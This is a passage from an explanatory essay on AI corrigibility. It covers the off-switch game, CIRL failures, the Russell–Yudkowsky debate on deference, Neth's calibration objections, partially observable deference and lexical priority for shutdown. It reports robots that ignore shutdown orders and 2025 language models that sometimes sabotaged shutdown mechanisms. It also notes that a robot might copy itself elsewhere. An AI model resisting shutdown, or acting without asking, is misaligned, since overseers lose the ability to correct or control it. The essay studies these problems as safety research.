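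A smaller error would have the same effect in the hotel example. Suppose the designers define the value of a booking as Alice's enjoyment of the room and forget about the price. The robot correctly predicts that she would enjoy a room she can't afford, then treats her refusal as a mistake because its definition of value is wrong. This could happen even if its predictions of her enjoyment were perfectly calibrated. If it searches through many hotels, Goodhart's curse also makes it likely to choose a particularly overpriced one.

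Formal work has found similar failures in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. In CIRL, a robot tries to maximise a human's reward while learning what that reward is. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a robot with a sign error in its model of the reward. Its beliefs never converge on the truth, and it can ignore instructions to shut down. The off-switch game's theorems are less reassuring when programmers have made such an error, which is when people most need an off switch.

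*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) makes a related point about a robot that considers the wrong set of possible human preferences. If none of those preferences would make a human's order the best choice, the robot won't obey even the first order it receives. The wrong set can therefore make the robot overconfident and less obedient than it should be.

### Replies to the learning objection

Russell and Yudkowsky discussed the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell replied that a robot could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out the right one from the start. Under Bayes' rule, evidence can raise a small positive probability but not a probability of zero. If the robot settled on a goal that was slightly wrong but still gave people 99.9% of the best possible result, they would probably be much better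 off than without its help.

Russell also pointed out that continuing to observe people is itself an action. It might use scarce resources or block a railway line, so the robot should ask permission for that too, unless it is certain that observing is harmless.

Yudkowsky answered that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would settle on a target far from human values. The robot also stops learning when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain, and then acts on the evidence it has.

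They also disagreed about how much such a rule achieves. Russell compared it to an algorithm for finding square roots, which is real progress over guessing the root of a very large number. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning values could be progress toward a system with the right goal, but said it would not help people switch off a system with the wrong goal.

Another reply is that fully updated deference is not a separate problem. Suppose the robot considers the right goal possible and believes that shutting down would be bad for people. If it is correct, people gain by leaving it on, and if it is wrong, it has made an ordinary mistake, which a more capable robot should be less likely to make. The difficulties would then be choosing a good prior (the robot's starting beliefs) and keeping its later beliefs accurate.

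This reply is persuasive only if the robot's prior is good, and people want an off switch partly because they can't be sure it is. A robot with a bad prior can reason perfectly from it and find no mistake to correct.

Some researchers accept that a fully informed robot might resist shutdown but don't consider this the main problem. If it had learned what people want, it could be safe even if people couldn't correct it. The harder task would be designing a learning process that teaches a robot what people want. In practice, robots won't learn everything about human preferences, so some uncertainty should remain when people start using them.

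Uncertainty may also be useful for a limited time. Designers must still specify how a robot should learn human values, but a robot that is far from learning them has good reasons to ask. Better models of human decisions might keep pace with AI for long enough to be useful. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a different approach, proposed by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in which training rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown. This might make a willingness to accept correction stable without relying on the robot to calculate that asking is worthwhile.

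According to Astral Codex Ten, the dispute depends on whether a robot can end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. In his replies, Russell makes a good case that uncertainty makes a robot cautious while it is learning. He doesn't show that uncertainty makes the off switch dependable, because the safeguard relies on a good prior and would fail if the designers had made a serious mistake in it.

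### Why good calibration is not enough

In the off-switch game, overconfidence removes the incentive to defer whenever the human might wrongly refuse. A well-calibrated robot may also lose this incentive, even if its target is right. A robot with good evidence may correctly be 90% sure that Alice would like a room. It would then stop deferring if she gave the wrong answer more than 1.2% of the time.

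Neth points out that such misleading answers are common. Alice may lie or deceive herself about what she wants, or the robot may mishear her. For any error rate above zero, a confident enough robot will prefer not to defer to her.

Listening to Alice is also different from deferring to her. Take the robot that believes U is between −10 and 90, and suppose that her answer is wrong 2% of the time. If she refuses, the robot concludes that she probably does dislike the room, with a probability of 84%. But if she dislikes it, the average loss is only 5, and if she likes it, the average benefit is 45. Booking is still worth about 2.8 on average after her refusal:

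0.16 × 45 − 0.84 × 5 ≈ 2.8 (before rounding the probabilities)

The robot would therefore listen to her refusal and book the room anyway. Neth accepts that this could be reasonable if the robot has a good prior. But the reason for making robots uncertain was that people find it hard to write down exactly what they want, and writing a good prior over everything they might want may be just as hard. The mistake could also be much more serious than booking a bad hotel. Neth borrows Russell's example of a robot with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A robot confident enough in that plan may go ahead without asking.

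Neth's other objection is that a robot may not value learning. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes an agent expect a worse result. The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is too hard to compute in many realistic problems, and a sensible robot might doubt that its future reasoning will be flawless.

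An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may also refuse free information, because the information could mislead it. This is a problem for designers who want cautious robots, but refusing to ask isn't always dangerous. If Alice can make mistakes in Russell's hotel example, both acting and asking could leave her 40 worse off, so a robot that considered only the worst outcome would switch itself off.

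*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) showed that deference can fail even when the human makes no mistakes and both sides have accurate beliefs and the same aim. In its example, an AI assistant has code that may delete a user's unwanted files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations of version and code type are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

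| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks without revealing the type of code, the user should let the code run only on version 2.0, so the average result is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The assistant does better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. The user again allows modern code only on version 2.0, so the average is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

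If the assistant could tell the user which type of code it had, the user could make every decision correctly and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues proved that an AI can always defer without loss to a rational human who knows everything it knows. But giving the human only somewhat more information, or allowing only limited communication, can make the AI defer less.

In this example, the assistant's decision not to ask benefits the user. But a user who saw only the code running could not tell whether the assistant had useful private knowledge or was overconfident. This makes it hard to design a rule that lets an AI skip a question only when it should.

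### Putting the shutdown instruction first

Some researchers want a robot to obey a shutdown instruction even when it is certain that it should continue. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the instruction lexical priority. The robot first compares its options by whether they obey the instruction, and considers the rest of its task only to break ties. No gain would then be large enough to make it disobey, whereas a robot facing an ordinary penalty of 1,000 for disobeying would still do so for a gain of 1,001.

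The priority has to depend on what the human says. A robot that always preferred to be off would try to get people to press the button, and one that always preferred to stay on would try to stop them from pressing it. Under the proposal, shutting down is the better option for the robot if the human says "shut down", and staying on is better if the human says "don't shut down". *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a related framework by Nayebi, which provably meets formal criteria for accepting correction without requiring the robot to be uncertain about human preferences.

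Telling current systems that an instruction has priority may not be enough to make them follow it. Benavoli and colleagues cite tests in which several 2025 language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence, than when it was in the user's message.

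Lexical priority also needs a correct definition of obedience. If the definition covers only the off switch, a robot might leave the switch working but first copy itself to another computer. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot would find it hard to learn the right preferences about shutdown from examples of people's choices. A very strict rule could also make the robot useless. If the robot ranked actions by their probability of obedience, it would give up any amount of useful work to raise that probability by one in a billion.
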